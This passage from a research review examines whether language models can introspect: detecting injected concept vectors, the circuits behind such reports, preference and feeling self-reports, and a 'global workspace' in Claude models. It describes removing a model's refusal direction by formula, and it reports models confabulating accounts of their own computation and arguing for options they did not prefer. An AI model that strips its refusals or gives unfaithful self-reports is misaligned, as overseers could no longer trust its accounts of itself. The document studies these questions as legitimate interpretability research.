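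The evidence carriers suppress a much smaller group, the gate features, in layers 45 to 61. Gate features make the model more likely to answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and become less active when researchers either add or subtract a concept vector. When enough of them are suppressed, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report an injection.

Macar and colleagues tested each link. When they held up to 200 gates at their control-trial level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' reduced activity into control trials, the model falsely claimed an injection on up to 25.1% of them. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, which is consistent with the carriers normally suppressing it. But detection fell from 38.6% to 13.8% only after they reset 441,000 carriers, so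 no small group of carriers is essential.

The features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no measurable effect. Gemma's positive reports therefore seem to come from removing a "no", which counts against the idea that injections simply promote agreement.

Naming the injected concept relies mostly on different mechanisms from detecting the injection. Detection was best with injections in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving towards the late layers. Holding the gates at their control level reduced forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. A model whose gates stay at that level can deny an injection and still have access to the injected concept, which could explain replies like the one about the calm ocean.

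The circuit partly explains which concepts Gemma misses. Gemma detected "garlic" on every trial and "trees" on 97%, but never "irony", "karma" or "silk". The main gate stays more active for concepts Gemma seldom detects, but the relationship is weak (a correlation of −0.23 between the gate's activity and detection), so that one gate explains little of the variation. The length of the concept vector does not explain it either. Longer vectors were, if anything, slightly harder to detect, which counts against a simple alarm for large activations. Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best on abstract nouns, so findings may not carry over between models.

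In Gemma's base model, the main gate shows a much weaker version of this pattern, and no single MLP stands out when researchers replace it. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training builds the circuit. Their comparison of gates is slightly biased against the base model, because they used a transcoder trained on the finished assistant for both models. But the MLP replacements do not depend on transcoders, and they support the same conclusion. Nobody has yet traced the circuit through OLMo's checkpoints, so the evidence on when detection appears and the evidence on how it works come from different models.

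### Gates and routers in smaller models

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. Instead of a yes-or-no question, they asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue and no second model had to grade the reply. They did not use transcoders.

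The researchers then used an automatic search to find the attention heads whose outputs most affected whether the model reported a position at all. The search picked 32 middle-layer heads in each model, 3–4% of the total, which the researchers call gate heads. They tested the gate heads by swapping the heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

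| Model | Correct position on injection trials | Correct "none" on control trials | "None" on injection trials, before and after resetting gate heads | Position claimed on control trials, before and after copying in gate heads from an injection run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
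| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. These accuracies overstate performance because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. They also don't show how much the results varied. When the labels were digits in random order, for example, Llama answered "none" on only 13.3% of control trials.

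One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, largely determine which position the model names. On injection trials, they attend more to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected these heads' attention to a different position, the models named that position in 63% of cases for Qwen, 70% for Llama and 36% for Gemma. In another test, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the second word about 38–40% of the time and the first less than 5%.

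The two studies use the word "gate" for different things. In Macar and colleagues' circuit, the gates are MLP features that an injection has to silence, and no single attention head seems to matter. In Zou and colleagues' circuit, the gates are attention heads that have to pass on a signal from the injection. This difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou and colleagues' task is to find one altered word among ten, which requires moving information from that word to the end of the prompt, and only attention can do that. Zou and colleagues also did not study the MLPs. Both circuits keep the decision to report something separate from the content of the report.

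The comparison is also limited because the injections worked best in early layers. The best setting was layer 3 for Qwen and the very first layer for Llama and Gemma, at three to six times the normal size of the activations. Even so, injecting a concept this early had a different effect from changing the text. When the researchers replaced a word in the prompt with the concept word and injected nothing, the models picked out that position at most 11% of the time.

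### Removing refusals

If post-training teaches a model to deny having thoughts, undoing that lesson should raise detection. Macar and colleagues tried this on Gemma. They found a refusal direction r by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, and then removed it from the residual stream:

h′ = h − w((h · r)/|r|²)r

Setting w to 1 removes the entire component of h along r. The researchers let w vary between groups of layers and used an automatic search to find values that reduced refusals while keeping the replies coherent.

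At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials on which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%, far too little to account for the extra detections, so the edited model must be using information about the injection that the ordinary model does not report.

However, strength 2 is a weak setting for the ordinary model. Macar and colleagues chose it because the edited model became incoherent at higher strengths. At strength 4, the ordinary Gemma detects 38.2% of injections on average, with no false positives. Measured against that rate, removing refusals adds about 26 points of detection, rather than the 53 points found at strength 2.

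A simpler version of the edit also helped in other models, but unevenly. It widened the gap between detection and false positive rates by at most 58.2 points for Gemma and 14.6 for OLMo, and OLMo's average gain at strength 2 was negligible. Both maximums were selected from many combinations of layer and strength, each with just ten control trials. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help, so the effect is specific to refusal.

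Refusal and the gates seem to be separate obstacles to detection. After the edit, Gemma's gates behave much as before, and the direction that best separates detected from undetected concepts is almost unrelated to the refusal direction. Fine-tuning models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts also raised detection substantially. For injected concepts at least, this supports Shiller's suspicion that learned denials distort the results.

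The benefit does not extend to every kind of self-report. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models can tell their own answers from prefilled ones. The unedited models claimed their own answers more often than prefilled ones. Removing the refusal direction from six models brought this gap close to zero. In Gemma 3 27B, it fell to 2.4 percentage points, while removing random directions left it at 17.6. In four smaller models, removing random directions also reduced the gap, but by less.

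A likely reason is that these prefills were hostile, written to get a model to comply. A model can disown such text by noticing that it would have refused, but it loses this evidence if it no longer refuses. Refusal therefore helps with this kind of introspective report, even though it interferes with another.

### Training a single vector

For their other elicitation method, Macar and colleagues trained one vector and added it to Gemma's activations at a fixed layer on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, with the target answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word…" on injection trials and a plain denial on control trials. On 100 concepts not in the training set, the best version raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, still with no false positives.

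The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so the information that distinguishes the two kinds of trial has to come from the rest of the network. The vector also helped the model report injections in layers after its own, and the layers at which injections worked best stayed roughly the same. Macar and colleagues infer that the vector mainly amplifies an ability the model already had.

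It did not make Gemma better at knowing itself in general. Macar and colleagues tested the model, with and without the vector, on tasks that had nothing to do with injected concepts:

| Test | Without the vector | With the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises prefilled text as not its own | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Admits that a hint changed its answer (general knowledge questions) | 37.5% | 21.5% |
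| Admits that a hint changed its answer (graduate-level science questions) | 44.6% | 19.4% |

Its answers in these tests were also about half as long or shorter. The target answers in training were short and confident, and the model apparently learned that style along with the task. It became more likely to claim any text as its own, which is the opposite of what better self-knowledge would produce.

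### Hidden ability, lower threshold or new skill

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes these gains as evidence of an ability that models have but usually fail to show. A sceptic could reply that both methods just make "yes" easier to say, and some evidence supports this. The logit lens shows a general push towards "YES" in the trained vector, and the main gate is suppressed when the vector is in place, even before counting the effect of the injection.

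But a lower threshold is compatible with a hidden ability to detect injections. Suppose the network already favours "yes" more on injection trials than on control trials, but still answers "no" on both. An equal shift towards "yes" on every trial could then change the answer on many injection trials without changing it on the control trials. The extra reports would be correct because the network was already detecting the injections; otherwise, false alarms would have risen just as much. This seems the best explanation of most of Gemma's gain in detection, though properly separating sensitivity from threshold requires more than one pair of detection and false-alarm rates.

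This may not be true of smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small open models, injections raised the score for "yes" only through a general shift towards agreement, regardless of the concept. Because there is no difference between the trials to uncover, a lower threshold would only produce more false alarms. The paper acknowledges that larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may be different.

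Some of the trained vector's effect looks like a new skill. It improved naming by 21.9 points even when the researchers had already written the "yes" for the model, which a lower threshold for saying "yes" cannot explain. But the vector was trained on single-word answers, and that alone might improve naming.

According to Macar and colleagues, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa trained models more heavily, fine-tuning them to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, again on concepts outside the training set and with no false positives. But *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which found that models do not report injected states of pain, notes that the skill carries over only to concepts whose vectors are close to those used in training. A model with a hidden general ability to monitor itself should not need such close examples, so the fine-tuning may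 instead have taught the models to recognise a family of vectors.

### Whether the circuit represents the model's own state

Zou and colleagues argue that their circuit provides indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, Lindsey's fourth criterion, because something evaluates the signal before the model reports it. If the model translated the injection directly into a label, supplying the router heads with the location should be enough to produce the label. But when the gate heads were reset and the router heads still carried the location, the models answered "none" on 54–76% of injection trials, compared with 24–38% normally.

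That rules out the simplest kind of blurting, but the same structure would also be useful in tasks that don't involve introspection. A model asked to find the misspelt word in a list also has to decide whether there is one and where it is, and it could easily use separate components for the two decisions. Zou and colleagues' case is different because the anomaly is in the activations and the text is the same. This difference supports grounding and internality, but it doesn't establish whether any part of the circuit represents the anomaly as a fact about the model.

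Macar and colleagues' main gate shows little sign of representing anything about the model's thoughts. In ordinary text, it is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO" or "I can't say no". It looks like a general component for negative answers, which the injection happens to switch off. Such a gate can control the report without representing those thoughts, so any metacognitive representation would have to lie earlier, among the evidence carriers or in what they jointly compute.

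Singh and colleagues' tests for a real monitor give a mixed result. Zou and colleagues injected random vectors as large as their concept vectors, and the models claimed a position no more often than on control trials (3.4% against 3.3% for Qwen, for example). They present this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, and it does show that the models weren't responding to the vectors' size. But the models also failed to detect a very large disturbance of their own processing, which a general monitor should catch. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between concept and random vectors, because the researchers had selected only the concepts for success.

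The most suggestive evidence comes from a small experiment in an appendix to Macar and colleagues' paper. They took the average difference between detected and undetected concepts and added it to Gemma's activations during ordinary conversations. The difference between the concept vectors themselves made the replies sound more assertive but no more surprised. The difference measured at layer 45, after the network had processed the injection for several layers, made them sound more surprised as well. By then, the network may have computed something like "this is unexpected", which was not in the original vector. This comes close to meeting Lindsey's criterion, except that surprise can equally be about something the model has read.

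## Whether reports track states that nobody has injected

In normal use, the states a model is asked to report come from the text or from training, not from vectors added to its activations. For example, a user might ask an assistant why it preferred one hotel to another, or how it feels about a conversation. A circuit that reacts to injected vectors may not help the model report these states.

An experimenter who injects a state knows what it is. Without injection, researchers have to infer the state from the model's behaviour, measure it in the activations or create it through training. They also have to rule out that the model worked out its answer from the text, because ordinary states leave plenty of traces there.

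### Predicting one's own answers

In Binder and colleagues' 2024 experiment, described earlier, Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to behave differently, its predictions about itself changed to match. The researchers did not get the same result on more complex tasks.

The predictions were accurate on the simple tasks, and they seem to be grounded in whatever produces the behaviour, since they changed along with it. They also meet the internality criterion, because the model predicts its answer without first writing it out. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access and doubt only that the model represents its own states. If the model succeeds by self-simulation, working out its answer and then checking it, it needn't represent anything about itself.

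The comparison with another model also has a weakness. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested models' judgements about language. A model's statements matched its own linguistic knowledge better than another model's statements did, but similarity between models largely explained this advantage, according to a summary in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026).

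Suppose that models A and B agree about 95% of sentences, while A and C agree about only 70%. If each model reports its own judgement of each sentence, A's reports will predict A's behaviour much better than C's will, but only slightly better than B's. A therefore appears to have special knowledge of itself only when compared with C. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies, so some of the 17-point gap may reflect differences between the models, even though GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers.

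This objection doesn't rule out self-simulation, because every model resembles itself more than any other model does. Self-simulation and similarity therefore predict the same result unless the model is compared with a near copy of itself. For knowledge of language, that fairer comparison gave little evidence of privileged access.

### Labels taken from the activations

Another approach is to measure a state in the activations and see whether the model can report the measurement. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short first-person statements, some of which described wrongdoing, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They trained a classifier to find a direction w in the activations that separates the good deeds from the bad, then calculated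 a score for each statement:

score = w · h

Here h is the model's activations on the statement. The researchers labelled each statement high or low according to its score. In a fresh conversation, they showed the model statements with their labels and asked it to label new ones. In another version, they replaced w with a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a lot, so that no human judgement went into the labels. The model scored well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

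Singh and colleagues point out that the model could have inferred from the examples that the label marks wrongdoing, then judged the new statements by reading them. To test this, they shuffled the good and bad labels at random before training the classifier. Training still produces a direction in the activations, and every statement has a definite score along it, but the score no longer corresponds to anything a reader would notice. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B and a small Qwen model.

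For the principal components, simple classifiers trained on as many examples as the model was given predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Their only input was the average of each statement's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it, so they had no information about word order or context.

The embedding result shows that the task does not require introspection, though a model could still have used it. The shuffled labels are stronger evidence against introspection, because the model fails when the words don't help it. But the test is harsh, since a person who can report being hungry could not report the value of an arbitrary combination of their neurons. The failure is evidence against a general ability to read off any direction in the activations, but much weaker evidence against an ability to report states that mean something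 to the model.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied a more meaningful state, the conflict between what a model has learned and what its prompt states. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might be given a text naming Rome instead. They measured the strength of each belief across the model's layers and sorted the results into three levels. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict the level for new cases.

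Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of just two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". These inputs contained no sign of a conflict.

| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of classifier that saw two names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, what it knows | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, what the prompt claims | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, what it knows | 48% | 57% |
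| Gemma 3 27B, what the prompt claims | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on something simple, such as how common a name is, since models know more about famous places and are harder to persuade to change their answers about them. The comparison may favor the classifiers, because the researchers trained them on half of the 900 examples. Even so, a model that used its own state should have beaten a guess based on two names, and neither model did.

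Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer. The model then gave higher estimates for the prompt's claim and lower ones for its own knowledge. This shows that its estimates depend on its activations, but a model that guessed from the names would react the same way, because the injection alters its representation of the names. These reports are only moderately accurate, and the experiments establish neither grounding in the measured state nor internality.

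### Preferences created by training

If the state is a set of random numbers, a model cannot guess it from common sense or from the words in the prompt. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to choose between products or services on behalf of invented characters, each with hidden preferences. In the version that Atkinson and colleagues used, a character's preferences are five random weights between −100 and 100, and the value of an option is

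U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Each x is one attribute of the option, such as a hotel's noise level, rescaled from 0 to 1. Each p is the weight the character gives that attribute. In an invented example, a character gives room size a weight of 100 and noise a weight of −50. A hotel with scores of 0.8 for room size and 0.6 for noise is worth 80 − 30 = 50, and one with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 is worth 50 − 5 = 45, so the character prefers the first.

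The training data contains only pairs of options and the letter of the right choice, not the weights. The researchers ask the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighted each attribute, so it cannot infer the answer from its earlier choices.

Plunkett and colleagues found that models accurately reported how much weight they gave different factors in their decisions, and that training on such reports improved their accuracy. Singh and colleagues describe the study's controls against guessing from the input as strong. But they add, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

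Atkinson and colleagues found that a model can accurately report how it weighs factors in its choices without being trained on such reports. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, estimated from those choices how heavily it weighed each factor, and compared these estimates with the weights it reported. After 1,000 training steps, the estimated weights closely matched the intended ones (a correlation of 0.82), but the reported weights correlated only weakly with the estimated ones (0.25). By 3,000 steps, the match between estimated and intended weights had risen only slightly, to 0.92, while the match between reported and estimated weights had risen to 0.83.

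The model therefore learned to act on its preferences long before it could describe them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became as accurate. The 4B and 8B models even tended to report the opposite of their preferences, and the researchers cannot explain why.

The delay seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are. Atkinson and colleagues trained small additions to each layer, called adapters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later version of the model reacted five or six layers earlier than the first version. They then trained Qwen3 14B, which had failed to report its preferences, with adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports improved markedly.

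They suggest that a preference has to be early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to verbalize it. This is consistent with Lindsey's finding that the model sometimes mentioned a late-injected concept without detecting it. Both results suggest that a state can affect a model's behavior even when it occurs too late in the network for the model to describe it.

### An internal sign of an honest report

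Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise accurate reports without checking their content. If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce it should overlap with the parts that make the decision. They trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter added to the early version of the 32B model and the other to the late version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the decision and to the report, and compared the two sets of estimates using cosine similarity, the measure Lindsey used for "aquariums".

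The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the adapter contributed most at layer 38 for both reporting and deciding. In the inaccurate ones, its contribution peaked at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for deciding, so these models may have answered the question about their preferences without using the part of the network that held them.

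To test this directly, the researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. The inaccurate models needed 8–12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of that effect.

This is good evidence of grounding for a state that nobody injected, but the scores cannot yet serve as a lie detector. They overlap between the two groups, so a single low score proves little. A model might also report correctly through an unrelated process, making it what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator". In the main comparison, every accurate model is based on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the similarity could reflect longer training in general as well as accurate reporting.

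These preferences come closer to meeting Lindsey's criteria than the other states created by training. The later model's reports are accurate, probably grounded, and internal, since no text reveals how heavily it weights each attribute. But nothing suggests metacognitive representation. The model is asked how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but it has made no decision in that conversation. It is describing a lasting disposition, and Lindsey would call this self-modelling.

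### Feelings on a scale from 0 to 9

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states with a number. Anthropic, for example, has asked Claude models to rate their sentiment as part of its welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether such ratings match the models' activations.

They used eight open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and had each hold 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. For each model, they found directions in the activations for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The wellbeing direction, for instance, comes from the difference between the model's activations when told to act happy and when told to act sad. After each turn, they asked a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability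 for each:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the matching measurements in the activations fell. Within a turn, the ratings were also only weakly related to the state measured before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive link, that state explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. The state measured after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%.

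The rating question changed the state substantially. Martorell and Bianchi found that the state at the start of the model's answer to that question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from the state at the start of its next ordinary reply. A state's typical correlation was 0.50 between consecutive ordinary replies, but only 0.12 between an ordinary reply and the answer to the rating question.

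A question about the length of the previous reply moved the measurements as far as a question about the model's feelings did. The shift is therefore more likely to come from switching from chatting to writing a single digit than from being asked about feelings. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their directions may capture the emotion a model expresses in its text rather than a state independent of the conversation. They also note that the measurement after the question may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give. That would make the 13.6% look better than it is.

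The ratings carry some information about the models' internal states. Pushing the activations along one of the four directions moved the matching rating the right way in 25 of 32 cases. In the two smallest Llama models, however, only half of these effects were larger than the effect of every one of the 20 random directions.

Ratings also tend to reflect the wrong state. A rating was linked more strongly to the state it was meant to measure than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. The model's ratings of its own feelings were nearly as closely related to its ratings of the user's feelings as to its ratings of "the assistant", which is supposed to be the model itself. The model may be rating the general mood of the conversation, which anyone could judge by reading it.

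The ratings are therefore inaccurate, at least about the state before the question. The steering results show that they have some grounding, but their internality is doubtful, and there is no evidence of metacognitive representation. Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better, though the study tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters and used only one wording for each state.

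### States a model can put into words

The experiments so far leave open why a model can report some states and not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose that the answer depends on the form in which the network represents them. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their method, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. Unlike the logit lens, it corrects for the changes that later layers would have made to the numbers:

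p = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

h and W are the same as in the logit lens, and the norm step rescales the numbers. The matrix J records how a small change at this layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally ready to produce, rather than those it happens to be about to produce.

Each token in the vocabulary has a matching direction in the activations. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for what these active directions represent. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, we can report information and reason with it once the brain has broadcast it widely.

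In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered soccer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered rugby. Without any intervention, the lens's ranking of possible answers also closely matched the model's ranking across 14 categories. Because the model had chosen soccer without intervention, its original answer was a report on an ordinary state, although the researchers had to alter that state to show that the report depends on it.

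Gurnee and colleagues also tested ordinary concept vectors, which they made by Lindsey's method. They split each vector into the part that lies in the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size and tried to change the model's answer with each. The J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's rate fell to zero.

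With injected thoughts, too, the J-space part of a vector produced reports of the concept, while the rest produced few, even at much higher strengths. Most of an ordinary concept vector may therefore be impossible for the model to put into words, which could be one reason so many injections go unreported. But the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so this explains only how models name a concept, not how they detect it.

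With that opening and no injection, Sonnet 4.5's most likely guess was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model was reading the question. Stock answers like this one, or the "apple" of other models, may therefore be reports of a real internal state that the prompt produced.

### How a question makes a state reportable

A model can use information without being able to report it at that moment. Language models keep track of how many characters they have written on a line, because this helps them predict where the line will break. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with line breaks and set it different tasks. They then changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, only in the J-space.

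| Task | Is the count in the J-space? | Answer | Answer after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | No | Breaks the line in about the right place | Same place |
| Give the number of characters | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, in more places | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. The model had the count all along, but the count entered the J-space only when the task required it. This result is more encouraging about the effect of asking than the ratings of feelings are. A question can change the model's state by turning information the model already has into a form it can report, and the resulting answer can be right.

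In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model said the language was French when asked, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they inserted a French sentence into the passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, it still correctly answered yes. The model apparently doesn't need the J-space to notice that something doesn't fit, though it does need it to name the language. This resembles the difference between detecting an injected thought and identifying it, although the anomaly here is in the text.

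Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that Claude has trouble controlling patterns outside the J-space on request. It can control patterns inside the J-space, but imperfectly. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. Claude represented a concept less when told to ignore it than when told to think about it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

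### Signs of self-monitoring

Gurnee and colleagues also found the most direct candidate so far for a metacognitive representation. When they told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, the lens showed both "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

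If "damn" registers the model's failure to suppress a thought, it is a state about another state, as Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. But Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, because they haven't shown that the failure causes the word. The instruction alone might cause it, since people who try not to think of something usually fail, and the model's training data describes this. The model also didn't report any of this, so the result doesn't yet concern an introspective report.

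The model reacted similarly when the researchers wrote the start of its answer so that it went against the model's stated preferences, such as in a choice between animal welfare and cheaper food. The lens showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. The model can report a state in the J-space, but it does not necessarily do so.

Descriptions of experience also depend on the J-space. When the researchers suppressed its strongest contents, Claude's accounts of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical. Claude's descriptions of another person's feelings changed in the same way, so the J-space seems to supply the language for describing experience in general. Martorell and Bianchi's ratings were also not specific to the model, since they hardly distinguished it from the user.

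### How far to trust the workspace result

The Jacobian lens identifies directions that lead the model to say particular words, so those directions should be expected to affect what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Less circular evidence is that the same directions are also used in unstated steps of reasoning. When the model was given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed its answer from 8 to 6. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name and shows little in the first third of the network, so some states that seem unreportable may simply be ones it does not detect.

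Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of Anthropic's results on an open-weight model. His replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark, but they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring and point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain.

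### Which states models report best

Models report best on a concept they are currently using and can name in a word, such as a sport they have just chosen or the language of a passage. These reports meet the first three of Lindsey's criteria. Reports of preferences learned in training can meet them too, but the evidence comes from narrow tasks, and the ability appeared only in the largest models tested. Models predict their own behaviour well on simple tasks, though it is hard to show that a similar model could not predict it equally well. Their ratings of feelings are much less reliable, and they fail almost completely to report on directions in their activations that have no meaning.

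Models also seem better at reporting the contents of their processing than the method. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, all in a form the model could put into words. But when the earlier Claude model added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, its explanation described carrying the 1. Dehaene and Naccache think people can similarly introspect on slow, step-by-step thought but often invent explanations for the rest.

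## Whether introspection grows with capability

In Lindsey's comparison of Claude models, the two most capable did best, which suggests that introspection may develop further as models improve. "Improve" here can mean having more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), being more capable across a broad range of tasks, or being a later release with newer training data and post-training.

A model's size, post-training and general capability usually change together. Claude Opus 4.1 was newer and more capable than the models it outperformed, and its post-training may also have differed. Anthropic does not disclose the models' sizes. To find out which change matters, researchers have to hold the others fixed, and so far they have done this only with open models.

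### The Claude models compared

Lindsey tested nine released models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1.

| Test | Best models | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing and naming an injected thought | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lower rates, not strongly related to capability |
| Naming the injected concept when asked "What are you thinking about?" | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Significantly lower rates |
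| Telling an injected concept from the text | Opus 4 and 4.1 | All well above chance |
| Accepting a prefilled word after a matching injection | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Many show a smaller effect |
| Thinking about a word on request | No clear leader | All succeed |

The best evidence that introspection grows with capability is that Opus 4 and 4.1 led on four of the five tests, but this is only a few data points. If capability made no difference, the two most capable of nine models would take the top two places about once in 36 times. But Opus 4 and 4.1 are successive versions of one model, and if they count as one, it would come first one time in eight. The tests also use the same kind of concept vector, so a model that happens to respond well to those vectors would do well on several tests.

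Among the other seven models, success at noticing injected thoughts had no strong relationship with capability, partly because some older models tended to refuse the task. Lindsey acknowledges that the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause of their different success rates, which could lie in either pretraining or post-training.

On the remaining test, the older and less capable models typically showed a larger difference in how strongly they represented a word when told to think about it and when told not to. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still present in the last layer, where it could push the model towards saying the word, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. Lindsey suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next word they have to write, and that this word's representation may overwhelm all others in the last layers. This would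 be a simpler explanation for the fading than growing self-control.

### What is known about newer models

Most experiments on later Claude models don't measure detection. Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts into Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they wrote the start of its answer, including the claim to have noticed a thought. Wang and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 recognises inserted text, which it could do partly from the text's style. Neither result can be compared with Opus 4.1's 20% detection rate.

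Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over earlier models. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the card's chapter on model welfare, the model's answers about itself were less formulaic than its predecessors' and changed less in response to leading questions. The model's stated preferences also correlated with its internal representations of emotions.

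The correlation is the most relevant of these findings because it compares a report with a measurement of the activations. But the topic could explain both the report and the activations. A model that reads about a cruel task may represent distress and also say that it would rather not do the task, without basing its answer on that representation. More stable answers are even weaker evidence, since post-training can make a model repeat the same answer regardless of its state. The same caution applies to Claude Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own sentiment, which Anthropic says were in line with those of other recent models.

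Newer models' statements about themselves still depend on what they have just read. The commentary *Claude Opus 5* notes that the model put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, at 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 internal documents, including a draft of its own system card, the estimate fell to 15–35%. This estimate is a judgement about a philosophical question more than a report of a current state, and it may be reasonable to revise it in response to new information. Still, changing what a model has read can affect its estimate as much as the 17-point difference between the two models.

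In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) directly tested eight open models released in 2026, with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations on one sentence with either dropout or Gaussian noise, neither of which carries any meaning. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each.

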